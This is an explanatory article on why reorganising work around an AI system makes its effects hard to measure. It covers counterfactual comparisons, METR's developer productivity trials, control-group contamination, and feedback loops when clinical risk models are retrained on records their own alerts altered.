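# How reorganising work around an AI system makes its effects hard to measure

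## What is a counterfactual, and which one does an AI system need?

The counterfactual of an AI system is what would have happened to the same cases without it. Nobody can observe this directly, so an organisation has to estimate it before anyone can say whether the system has helped or harmed. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a year, and its caseworkers used to check each one by hand against payslips and rent agreements. The office then buys an AI system that reads the documents and flags likely mistakes, which caseworkers correct before any money goes out. A year later, the office pays the wrong amount on 6% of claims. The system's effect on that figure is still unknown, because without the system the office might have made more mistakes, or fewer.

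American states face a version of this choice. Under a 2025 federal law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more, counted in dollars, in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the national food-aid scheme, will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated an AI system that flags possible errors for reviewers to check before payment. In the simulation, 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% fell below it when reviewers used the flags together with statistical risk scores. This result assumes that the AI catches 80% of the errors visible in a case file and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at. It is not yet known whether a working office would reach those rates.

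### The outcome with the system and the outcome without it

Statisticians define an effect as a difference between two potential outcomes, in a notation that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out in a widely used form. Write u for a single claim, Y₁(u) for its outcome if the office handles it with the system, and Y₀(u) for its outcome if the office handles it without. Let the outcome be 1 if the office pays the wrong amount and 0 if it pays the right one. The effect of the system on that claim is then

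Y₁(u) − Y₀(u).

A value of −1 means that the system prevented an error, +1 that it caused one, and 0 that it made no difference. Holland stressed that an effect is always relative to some other cause. The system's effect is relative to whatever the office would have done instead, so the formula is incomplete until someone specifies that alternative.

Only one of the two outcomes occurs. Once a caseworker has settled a claim with the system's help, nobody can find out what they would have paid on that claim without it. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and he described two ways around it.

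One way to estimate a counterfactual relies on stability. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off infers what the switch does, because the room is presumably the same each time. This reasoning holds if the result does not depend on when one looks and the earlier setting does not affect the later result. It works poorly for an office, because a year of work with an AI system changes staffing, training and habits, and turning the system off does not reverse those changes.

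The other way is to estimate the average effect instead of the effect on a single claim. The average effect over all claims is E(Y₁) − E(Y₀), the mean outcome with the system minus the mean outcome without it. An analyst can estimate the first mean from claims that went through the system and the second from claims that did not. This estimate is reliable only if the two sets of claims are alike.

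A **baseline** is a set of measurements of the old process, taken before the system arrives. If the office made errors on 8% of claims last year and 6% this year, a before-and-after comparison puts the system's effect at a fall of two percentage points. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* rates such designs as a weak estimate of the counterfactual, particularly with a single measurement on each side, because other things may have changed in between.

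A **control group** is a set of cases, workers or sites that do not get the system, and their outcomes stand in for the counterfactual. The control group and the group with the system go through the same year, so a change in the benefit rules that affects everyone does not distort the comparison. Differences between the groups can still distort it. If managers give the system to their most experienced team, that team's low error rate reflects experience as well as software.

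**Confounding** occurs when something other than the system affects the outcome and also differs between the groups or periods being compared. It is common when an AI system is introduced as one part of a reform. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) give the example of risk scores that help American judges decide whom to hold in jail before trial. Jail populations fell in some places that adopted the scores, but prosecutors there were often changing their practices at the same time, so the two influences are hard to separate.

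**Random assignment** deals with confounding by using chance to decide which claims, workers or sites get the system. The two groups then have roughly equal shares of experienced caseworkers and difficult claims, and are also similar in ways that nobody recorded. Any remaining differences are due to chance and tend to shrink as the groups grow. Suppose the true error rates are 6% and 8%. With 5,000 randomly chosen claims in each group, chance would typically move the measured difference by about half a percentage point. With 500 in each, the typical error would be about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the 2-point effect. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* points out that AI systems are often easier to randomise than a new road or hospital, because an administrator can control who has access to them.

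Even in a randomised experiment, the result depends on how the control group works. If its caseworkers still follow the old manual procedure with the old staffing, the experiment compares the system with that procedure. If they work in an office already rebuilt around the system but cannot use it, the experiment instead compares the reorganised office with and without the system. The UK government therefore advises evaluators to document precisely what "business as usual" involves before the system arrives.

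### Accuracy and effect

Developers usually report how many errors a model flags and how many of its flags are right. These figures compare the model's output with the truth. An effect is a difference between two states of the world, and a correct flag improves the outcome only if someone acts on it.

Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, worked out the relation for hospital alerts, such as a warning that a newborn is at high risk of sepsis. They start from past records in which no alert ever fired, and count the true positives: patients for whom the model would have raised an alert and who did go on to fall ill. That count is the most the alert could be expected to prevent, because it cannot help patients it misses and treatment will fail some of those it finds. Let ρ be the risk of the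 bad outcome with the intervention divided by the risk without it, and suppose that ρ is the same for every patient. Then

outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives.

If the intervention always works, ρ is 0 and every true positive is a prevented outcome. If staff cannot act on the alert, ρ is 1 and the alert prevents nothing, however accurate it is.

The same formula applies to the benefits office. Suppose the office would have made 800 errors under the old process, and the system correctly flags 400 of them. If caseworkers correct half of the flagged errors before payment, the system prevents 200 errors. If they are too busy to open the flags, it prevents none, even though its measured accuracy is the same.

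The assumption that ρ is constant often fails as well. Schuler and colleagues describe two models with equal numbers of true positives, one of which finds patients who would respond to treatment while the other finds patients who are already "too far gone". Standard accuracy measures do not distinguish between them. In the same paper's simulated trial, the "patients" were points drifting along a line, the bad outcome was crossing a mark, and the intervention was a push backwards. On past data, 77% of the model's alerts were right when it was set to alert at an estimated risk of 20%, and 80% were right when it was set to 40%. With 1,000 patients in each arm of the trial, the 20% setting prevented 606 bad outcomes and the 40% setting prevented 74. Fewer alerts account for part of the drop, but the number prevented per alert also fell, from about two in three to about one in seven, because a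 push comes too late once the point has gathered speed.

Real deployments have failed at the same step. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot that randomly gave employment caseworkers access to a tool recommending a programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly a decade of data to evaluate a statewide system that predicts which pupils will drop out. Liu and colleagues summarise the evidence on that system as pointing to weak or null effects on student success. By contrast, they report that a data-driven advising scheme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. That trial tested predictions and advice together, which is closer to what an organisation adopts when it adopts an AI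 system.

### Four comparisons

An effect is always measured against an alternative, so the benefits office has a different effect to measure for each alternative. Four of these effects matter in practice, because each is relevant to a different decision.

The **never-adopted comparison** sets the system against a world in which the office kept its old process. It is the right comparison for judging whether buying the system was a good idea, and for advising a similar office that has not yet bought one. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what that world usually contains: manual rules, priority categories and officials' discretion, which have their own faults.

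The **switch-off comparison** is between the office as it is now and the same office with the system turned off. Managers can use it to work out what they would face if an outage, a court order or the supplier's bankruptcy made the system unavailable, and so how much to spend on a fallback.

The **rebuilt-alternative comparison** sets the system against the best non-AI process that the same money could buy today. It is the relevant comparison when the contract comes up for renewal. The UK government's central evaluation manual, the *Magenta Book*, has a similar distinction in its value-for-money questions, where evaluators ask whether a programme is cost-effective "compared to alternatives and compared to doing nothing". Chohlas-Wood comes close to this comparison for SNAP. Among the jurisdictions where both approaches got below 6%, reviewers guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times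 as much, at the median, as reviewers who also had AI flags. But the risk scores are also produced by machine learning, and the costs exclude building and integrating the tools. The simulations did not include better staff training or clearer instructions for applicants, which states are also trying.

The **previous-version comparison** compares the new version of the system with the one it replaced, and informs the decision whether to install an update. Suppliers update models far more often than anyone can run trials, so Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, ask how much an old trial can reveal about a new version. Suppose a hospital trial tested a model that raises an alert above a certain risk score. If the new version alerts only at higher scores, the trial already includes patients with and without alerts in the relevant range. If it alerts at lower scores, it will flag patients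 whose scores never triggered an alert in the trial, and the data can place only wide limits on their outcomes. The old results are also harder to apply because doctors who have learned to distrust a model with many false alarms may respond differently to a better one.

*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) narrows the limits by adding assumptions, for instance that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. It also allows that greater trust in the model may do harm when the model is wrong. Trial data can refute these assumptions but cannot prove them. A favourable result shows only that the update is better than its predecessor, not that the office is better off than it would be without AI.

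### The claims office in numbers

Suppose the office decides 10,000 claims a year and all the relevant error rates are known. With the current system the rate is 6%, or 600 errors a year.

| Comparison | Error rate under the alternative | Errors under the alternative | Effect of the current system | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-adopted | 8% | 800 | prevents 200 | Was adoption worthwhile? |
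| Switch-off | 12% | 1,200 | prevents 600 | What happens if the system stops? |
| Rebuilt-alternative | 5% | 500 | adds 100 | Should the office renew the contract? |
| Previous-version | 7% | 700 | prevents 100 | Should the office install the update? |

All four results are true of the same system in the same year. A supplier who quotes the 600 as the benefit of buying the system overstates it threefold. The switch-off and never-adopted figures differ by 400 because the office now makes 1,200 errors without the system, up from 800 before. Its staff may have left or lost practice, or the manual checklist may no longer exist. The more thoroughly an office dismantles its old process, the more valuable the system looks in a switch-off comparison, even if the system has not improved.

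Cancelling the contract tomorrow could still be unwise, even though the rebuilt alternative would save 100 errors a year. If the office turned the system off and took a year to build the new manual process, it would make 600 extra errors in that year and need six more years to offset them. If it kept the system running during the rebuilding, it would avoid those extra errors but pay for two processes at once. Errors are also only one outcome. Chohlas-Wood notes that extra checks could delay payments or burden applicants with requests for documents, and an office that cares about waiting times would have to fill in the table again using waiting times.

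Unlike the other rows, the never-adopted row depends on the assumption that the old process would have stayed at 8% this year, its rate before the system arrived. If claims had become harder and pushed the old rate to 9%, the system would have prevented 300 errors. If the office had been improving anyway and reached 6%, the system would have prevented none. Such changes are ordinary. SNAP error rates, for example, rose substantially across the country just after the pandemic and have since declined modestly. The office can still test the other three alternatives, with some effort, by switching the system off for a while, piloting a new manual process or running the previous version on a share of the claims. But it can no longer run this year's claims through the old process once the people, rules and records that made it up are gone.

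## How does reorganising work remove the comparison?

Most of the decisions that remove evidence about an AI system's effects are ordinary management decisions. For example, an office closes its manual checking team once the software works, or sends the easy cases to the system and the hard ones to people. Such changes most weaken the comparison between using the system and never having adopted AI. They least affect the comparison with a previous version of the system, because both sides of it use AI.

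### The old process disappears

An office can lose a comparison before the system arrives if nobody measures the old process. The benefits office knows that its earlier error rate was 8% only if someone rechecked a sample of finished claims. Without that baseline, it cannot compare before with after, and the never-adopted comparison has to rely on a control group alone. The other three comparisons are still possible. Staff memories are a weak replacement for the baseline. In a trial described below, software developers believed that AI had cut their working time by a fifth when it had lengthened it.

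Some organisations do have early enough measurements to compare work before and after they adopted AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed the same developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI to when AI tools wrote most of their code. But the company ordered everyone to use AI, so a change over those months could also be due to something else that affected the whole workforce.

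In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared the habits of 669 developers before and after their projects began using coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit code largely by themselves. Colleagues' reviews of new code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same change occurred among 228 developers on projects without agent activity. Without this control group, the change would have looked like an effect of the agents. One large difference remained after Awan subtracted the control group's trend: developers' written descriptions of their code changes grew 76.8% longer. The control developers may also have used AI in ways that left no trace in the project, so the wider trend could itself be partly an effect of AI.

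Once the system is running, the office has little reason to keep paying for the process it replaced. It drops the checklist, lets the licence for the old software lapse and stops assigning second checkers. After that, it can no longer give a control group the old process. Any new control group works in the reorganised office without the system, so the trial makes the switch-off comparison, even if managers present the result as the benefit of adoption. With the error rates used earlier, presenting it that way would overstate the benefit threefold.

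Withdrawing the old process also makes it harder to compare the AI system fairly with a rebuilt manual process. A pilot of the new manual process has to start from nothing, and in the first months staff will make mistakes that they would not make in a settled one.

Researchers who run trials of AI tools already find it hard to decide what the control group should have instead. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a study led from the research institute RAND, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running such trials. In some trials the control group had only an internet search engine, while in others they could consult human experts or use other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before the AI assistant Copilot arrived, so a trial of Copilot measures its advantage over those older tools. The practitioners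 recommended that every trial describe the technology or workflow that the AI displaces. Their advice comes mainly from research studies, many of them on biological risks, and only one of the 16 worked at an AI company.

Staff turnover also weakens the comparison, because an office can reinstate a written procedure but cannot easily bring back the people who knew how to follow it. Suppose half of the caseworkers have left since the system arrived, and their replacements have never checked a claim by hand. If the veterans still make errors on 8% of claims without the system and the newcomers on 16%, the office's error rate without the system is 12%. This is one way the switch-off figure could exceed the old 8%.

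Testing only the veterans can recover the never-adopted comparison if those who stayed resemble those who left and have not lost skill through lack of practice. The switch-off comparison remains measurable, but its result depends on when the test is run, since the system looks more valuable each time an experienced caseworker retires. The rebuilt alternative also becomes more expensive, because the office would have to recruit and train people for it.

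### The cases and the work change

Reorganisation also changes which cases people handle. Suppose 7,000 of the office's 10,000 claims are simple and 3,000 are complex. Under the old process, caseworkers made errors on 5% of the simple claims and 15% of the complex ones, which gives 350 + 450 = 800 errors. The office now lets the system settle the simple claims on its own and gives the complex ones to its caseworkers. Suppose also that the system is as accurate on simple claims as the caseworkers were, and that the caseworkers' accuracy on complex claims hasn't changed.

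The office still makes 800 errors, but the system's error rate is 5% and the caseworkers' is now 15%, nearly double their old average. Anyone who used the caseworkers as a control group would conclude that the system prevents ten errors per 100 claims, when its true effect is zero. The change in case mix therefore makes both the never-adopted and switch-off comparisons unreliable, because they need people without AI to handle the same kinds of case. It can also distort the previous-version comparison if the office gives a new version harder claims than the old one.

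The usual remedy is to make the comparison separately for simple and complex claims. This requires a record of each claim's difficulty, and some claims of each kind in both groups. In the example, caseworkers no longer handle any simple claims, so no statistical adjustment can show how well they would handle such claims today.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compared 487 work sessions in which developers used AI with 1,874 in which they did not. The two sets of sessions came from the same period and shared tools and review standards, and 22 developers appeared in both. But the developers chose which work to give the AI, so a larger sample of AI sessions would still include only work they thought worth delegating. The paper describes this selection as the flaw that more data could do least to fix.

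Over a longer period, people also start doing different work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems and their effects on software development, separates three quantities in a note on this problem:

- Uplift on old tasks is the factor by which AI shortens the mix of tasks that people did before they had it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the factor by which AI shortens the mix that people choose once they have it.
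- Uplift in value is the factor by which the value of their output rises when they are free to change the mix.

METR's example is a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Each takes an hour, so the day yields four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request and leaves documents unchanged. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The two time-based measures are

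old tasks: (4 + 4) ÷ (4 + 2) = 8 ÷ 6, a gain of 33%;

new tasks: (4 + 8) ÷ (4 + 4) = 12 ÷ 8, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value lies between the gains measured on old tasks and on new tasks, and depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a shortage of documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%. The three measures differ more when AI speeds up one kind of task much more than the other. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the gains are 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

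A manager who asks whether adoption was worthwhile wants to know the gain in value. A switch-off trial in which staff must do today's tasks by hand overstates that gain, because it measures uplift on new tasks. Some of these may be what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI lets them do the work with little effort. If the benefits office began sending every claimant a personal explanation of the decision, the hours caseworkers would need to write those letters by hand would not be hours saved, because the office would not have written them without AI.

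METR's ordering of the measures assumes that people know how much time AI saves them on each task and divide their day accordingly. If they misjudge the savings, the order can reverse.

### The control group starts using the tool

Even a properly chosen control group can stop being a valid comparison during the trial. Contamination occurs when people in the control group use the AI system, or use what others have learned from it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an employee with AI access who shares AI-written templates with colleagues in the control group. The colleagues' work improves, so the measured effect shrinks.

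The size of the bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let c be the share of the control group's claims that in practice get the system's full help, and suppose that the system helps those claims as much as any others. Then

measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect.

Suppose the system lowers the error rate from 8% to 6%, but the control group uses it on 30% of its claims. The control group's error rate is then 7.4%, and the measured effect is 1.4 percentage points instead of 2. An analyst who knows the 30% figure can correct the bias by dividing 1.4 by 0.7. But people may hide their use of the tool, so the analyst may not know that figure. They may also use it on exactly the claims where it helps most, whereas the correction assumes it helps those claims only as much as the average claim.

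Contamination damages whichever comparison the trial was meant to make, and it is unusually likely in trials of AI. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted AI with a clinical drug trial, in which the control group probably cannot get the drug, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. The interviewees suggested monitoring the control group, blocking AI websites, issuing restricted laptops and scheduling the two groups at different times. Some also offered participants an "amnesty" after the study, so that they could admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the researchers could exclude their data. These measures work best in short, closely supervised studies, which least resemble a year of ordinary office work.

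People in a control group may behave differently than they would have if their office had never bought the AI system, even if they never use it. The guidelines describe workers who lose motivation because colleagues have AI and they do not, which makes the system look better than it is. Others work harder to prove they can keep up, which makes it look worse.

Comparing a model with its previous version also has a weakness, because a supplier can change a model during a trial without telling anyone. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests although its name had not changed. If such an update reaches everyone at once, the groups may remain comparable, but the trial no longer measures the effect of a single version.

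### METR's two trials with software developers

Two METR trials, run less than a year apart with much the same method, provide the clearest record of a comparison breaking down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

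Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They usually recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review. Because they defined the tasks before the coin toss, they could not inflate the result by splitting the same work into more tasks when using AI.

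The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The researchers measured the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saves time. They adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, using the developers' own forecasts, because the coin had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The estimate was +19%: tasks took longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation, ran from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed that it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of 39% and 38%.

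The researchers found little forbidden AI use, with three cases in the 54 recordings they checked for it. They examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size of those projects and the unreliability of the AI's code. They warned against applying the result to less experienced programmers, smaller projects or later models.

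It is also uncertain how far the result would carry over to another trial. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumed that the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the probability of an average slowdown was between 66% and 79%, and a repeat of the trial could plausibly have found a large speedup or a large slowdown.

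METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that the new data gave an unreliable signal. The raw estimates did point towards a saving:

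| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later confidence intervals include zero, so chance alone could explain the apparent savings. But METR worried mainly about which people and tasks were missing from the data, and a larger sample would not have fixed that.

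More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI had the strongest reason to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

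Some developers also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of their tasks in that group. This causes a different problem, because random assignment makes the two groups of tasks alike only if the researchers can follow up every task they assigned. If developers abandon the slowest tasks in the group without AI, the average time for the rest falls and AI appears to save less time than it does.

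Recorded hours also became less reliable. Developers using agents often worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long they had spent on each task. Some reported that the quality of the finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between the two conditions. In that case, a difference in hours no longer measures a difference in the time needed to make the same product.

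METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay probably made people less willing to do tedious work without AI, so AI's growing appeal probably doesn't explain the whole rise in refusals. METR still judged from interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI were the main cause. It concluded that the tools probably saved more time than the estimates suggested, but its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter describes the method as "now unreliable".

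The two results are also hard to compare because the developers' normal way of working changed between them. In early 2025 only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and work without AI was still fairly close to their normal practice. By the end of the year, some had reorganised their work around agents. One developer in the later trial compared going back to the old way with crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The coin toss was the same, but it was moving from something like the never-adopted comparison towards the switch-off comparison. If these developers had become slower without AI, the tools would have looked more valuable. This would have worked against the bias from missing people and tasks, and METR's data cannot separate the two effects.

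### How much can withheld tasks change the result?

A small example shows how selection biases an average even when the coin toss is fair. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is

(60 × 5% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 23%.

Now suppose the developer withholds 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most. The trial covers the remaining 80, and their average saving is

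(60 × 5% + 20 × 50%) ÷ 80 ≈ 16%.

The trial can estimate the 16% correctly, since chance still decides which of the 80 tasks get AI. But that figure is accurate only for the tasks submitted, not for the developer's work as a whole. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only narrow the confidence interval around 16%. If the developer withheld all 40 tasks with large savings, the estimate would fall to 5%.

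Correcting the bias requires knowing how many tasks are missing and how much time AI would have saved on them. METR knew what share of developers had withheld some tasks, but not how many tasks they had withheld. An outside analyst, TFD (2026), used the published data to gauge how large the bias might be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated an average time saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated benefit saved 25%.

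These differences fit METR's explanation, because the tasks that developers had most reason to withhold resemble those on which AI helped more. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the savings for both were near the high end of what the data showed. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%. Most of the increase comes from the assumption about developers, because missing tasks alone would raise the figure only to about 10% by the same method. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after seeing that it produced a larger contrast, did not calculate the uncertainty, and presented the 20% as a deliberately high illustration. The estimate shows that selection could have hidden a much larger saving, but gives little reason to prefer 20% to, say, 10% or 30%.

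Changing the study design can solve one problem but create another. METR considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers could then no longer withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise for the same number of participants. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Researchers can also set the task themselves, which prevents withholding, but they then learn less about the work developers would have chosen.

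Another option is to give everyone AI and compare different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The pilot randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance the others reached in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason for refusing.

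The drawback is that the pilot compares the AI system only with its previous version. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes repeating such tests with each new generation of models. Multiplying the results would show the total gain since the first generation tested if the tasks stayed the same, but the post warns that they do not. Even an unbroken series could not show the gain over working without AI unless someone had compared the first generation with no AI while people were still willing to work without it.

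### When is the right time for a trial?

Running the trial early, before the old process has gone, does not solve the problem, because it tests the system inside a workflow designed for people working without it. Suppose the benefits office runs a trial in the third month, when caseworkers are still learning to use the flags and still follow the old checklist. The error rate is 8% without the system and 7% with it, an effect of one percentage point. Two years later, after the office has reorganised, a second trial finds error rates of 12% without the system and 6% with it, a switch-off effect of six points. If the old process would have stayed at 8%, the true benefit of adoption is two points, which neither trial measures.

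Early results can also be too favourable. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. With agents, the obstacle was review, because each change took longer to check and a larger share of changes needed revision. A trial that timed only the writing of code would have overstated the firms' gain. A firm that later reorganised its reviews might get more of the benefit, but it would also have changed the process it needed as a baseline for measuring that benefit.

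The danger of delaying evaluation has been recognised in medicine for decades. Foote (1987), in *Assessing Medical Technology Assessment*, warned that without evaluation, technologies could become entrenched before anyone had established their safety, effectiveness or cost. A more general version of the problem is named after David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology have by then formed around it.

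Collingridge's dilemma is about controlling a technology, and it assumes that people at least learn more about the technology's effects over time. After an office reorganises around an AI system, managers learn how the system fails and what it costs to run, but it becomes harder to estimate how the office would have performed had it never adopted the system. Extensive access to an organisation does not necessarily solve this. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

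The best time for a trial is after people have learned to use the system and before they have given up the alternative, but that period is hard to recognise while it lasts. Surgeons who are still learning a new operation may get worse results than it will eventually give, so an early trial can mislead. It is often clear only in hindsight when they had learned enough, and by then they may no longer agree to let chance decide which patients get the older treatment. Developers in METR's trials reached a similar point within months. In the first half of 2025, 16 developers accepted random assignment, but some refused it in the trial that began that August, even though participants could still choose which tasks to submit.

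## Why can a deployed system's own records mislead?

An organisation that cannot run a trial usually still has the system's own records, which list every prediction and how each case turned out. Comparing the two can mislead if people act on the predictions. Doctors treat the patients a risk score flags, for example, and this changes what happens to those patients. Weather forecasts can be fairly tested this way, because forecasting rain does not make it rain. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use this contrast in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* to explain why a model's apparent accuracy can change once people act on it. Researchers call a prediction **performative** if it influences the outcome it predicts.

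### Successful warnings look like errors

Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients and gives each of them a 40% risk of a serious complication. The model is right, because 400 would have the complication without treatment. Doctors treat all 1,000, the treatment halves the risk, and 200 have the complication. The hospital's records show a rate of 20%, so the model appears to have overstated the risk twofold.

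A model is **calibrated** if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies, so that 40% of the patients with a score of 40% have the complication. The hospital's model was calibrated before anyone acted on it, but it no longer is, because treatment prevents some of the complications it predicts. More effective treatment therefore makes the model look less accurate. If treatment had prevented every complication, all 1,000 warnings would look like false alarms.

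The records fit equally well with a second explanation, that the true risk was only 20% and the treatment did nothing. In that case the system has prevented no complications, rather than the 200 implied by the first explanation. More data of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict a 20% complication rate among treated patients.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure does not drop, so the warning looks mistaken. Staff may then stop trusting a model that is helping them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest tracking how often clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they usually do, a fall in accuracy is more likely to be a sign of success, but this still does not measure the model's effect.

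Schuler and colleagues point out that when a model scores the same patient every hour, an alert can change the patient's later condition, and therefore the later scores. Calculating their upper limit on preventable outcomes also requires records made without alerts, which a hospital stops collecting once the system is live for everyone.

### Retraining on the altered records

Suppliers retrain models to keep up with changes in patients and medical practice. If the hospital's supplier fits a new version to last year's records, patients like the 1,000 above will get a score of 20%, because that is how often they had the complication. The hospital treats only patients who score above 30%, so it stops treating this group. Their risk returns to 40%, and 400 of them have the complication.

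The new version would have been more accurate on last year's records, since it predicts the recorded 20% and the old version predicted 40%. Anyone comparing the two versions by accuracy would therefore choose the one that leads to 200 extra complications. If the supplier retrains again a year later, the score goes back to 40% and treatment resumes. With yearly retraining, the hospital would alternate between 200 and 400 complications, an average of 300, whereas keeping the original model would have held the number at 200.

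Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this practice **naive updating**. An analyst fits a new model to the latest records and installs it in place of the old one, without allowing for the old one's influence on those records. Write X for a patient's characteristics, Y for the outcome and ρ₀ for the first model's score. The first model estimates the probability of Y given X. The second estimates

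P(Y | X, do(ρ₀)),

where "do(ρ₀)" means that the hospital calculated the old score and gave it to its staff. But the hospital withdraws the old score when it installs the new one, so the new model describes conditions that no longer hold.

Repeated updating produces a sequence of scores for patients of a given kind:

ρₑ₊₁ = h(ρₑ).

Here h(z) is the risk that remains after staff have responded to a score of z. It falls as z rises, because a higher score prompts more treatment. Liley and colleagues prove that if the remaining risk changes only gently with the score, the scores converge to a value z₀ for which z₀ = h(z₀). The model then predicts the risk that remains after staff have acted on its score. If h falls by one percentage point or more for each one-point rise in the score near z₀, the scores end up alternating between two values unless they start at z₀. The hospital with the 30% threshold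 follows this alternating pattern, although its response is more abrupt than the smooth one in the proof.

Even when the scores converge, the result may be bad for patients. For example, doctors might match the strength of treatment to the score, so that a score of 40% leads to treatment that cuts the risk by 40%. If the untreated risk is 40%, then h(z) = 0.4 × (1 − z). Successive scores are 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, and they settle at about 28.6%. The final model is perfectly calibrated, but 28.6% of these patients have the complication, compared with 24% under the original model, which seemed to overstate the risk. The hospital saves money by giving less treatment, but it never decided to accept more complications in return.

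The problem can arise even when the statistical work is good. The convergence result assumes that every new model fits its data perfectly, that patients come from the same population each time and that staff always respond to a given score in the same way. It also assumes that analysts use only the latest round of data, with each patient's characteristics as they were before staff intervened. In a separate result, Liley and colleagues show that a supplier's methods can improve from one version to the next while measured performance gets worse. A hospital might then reject a better update.

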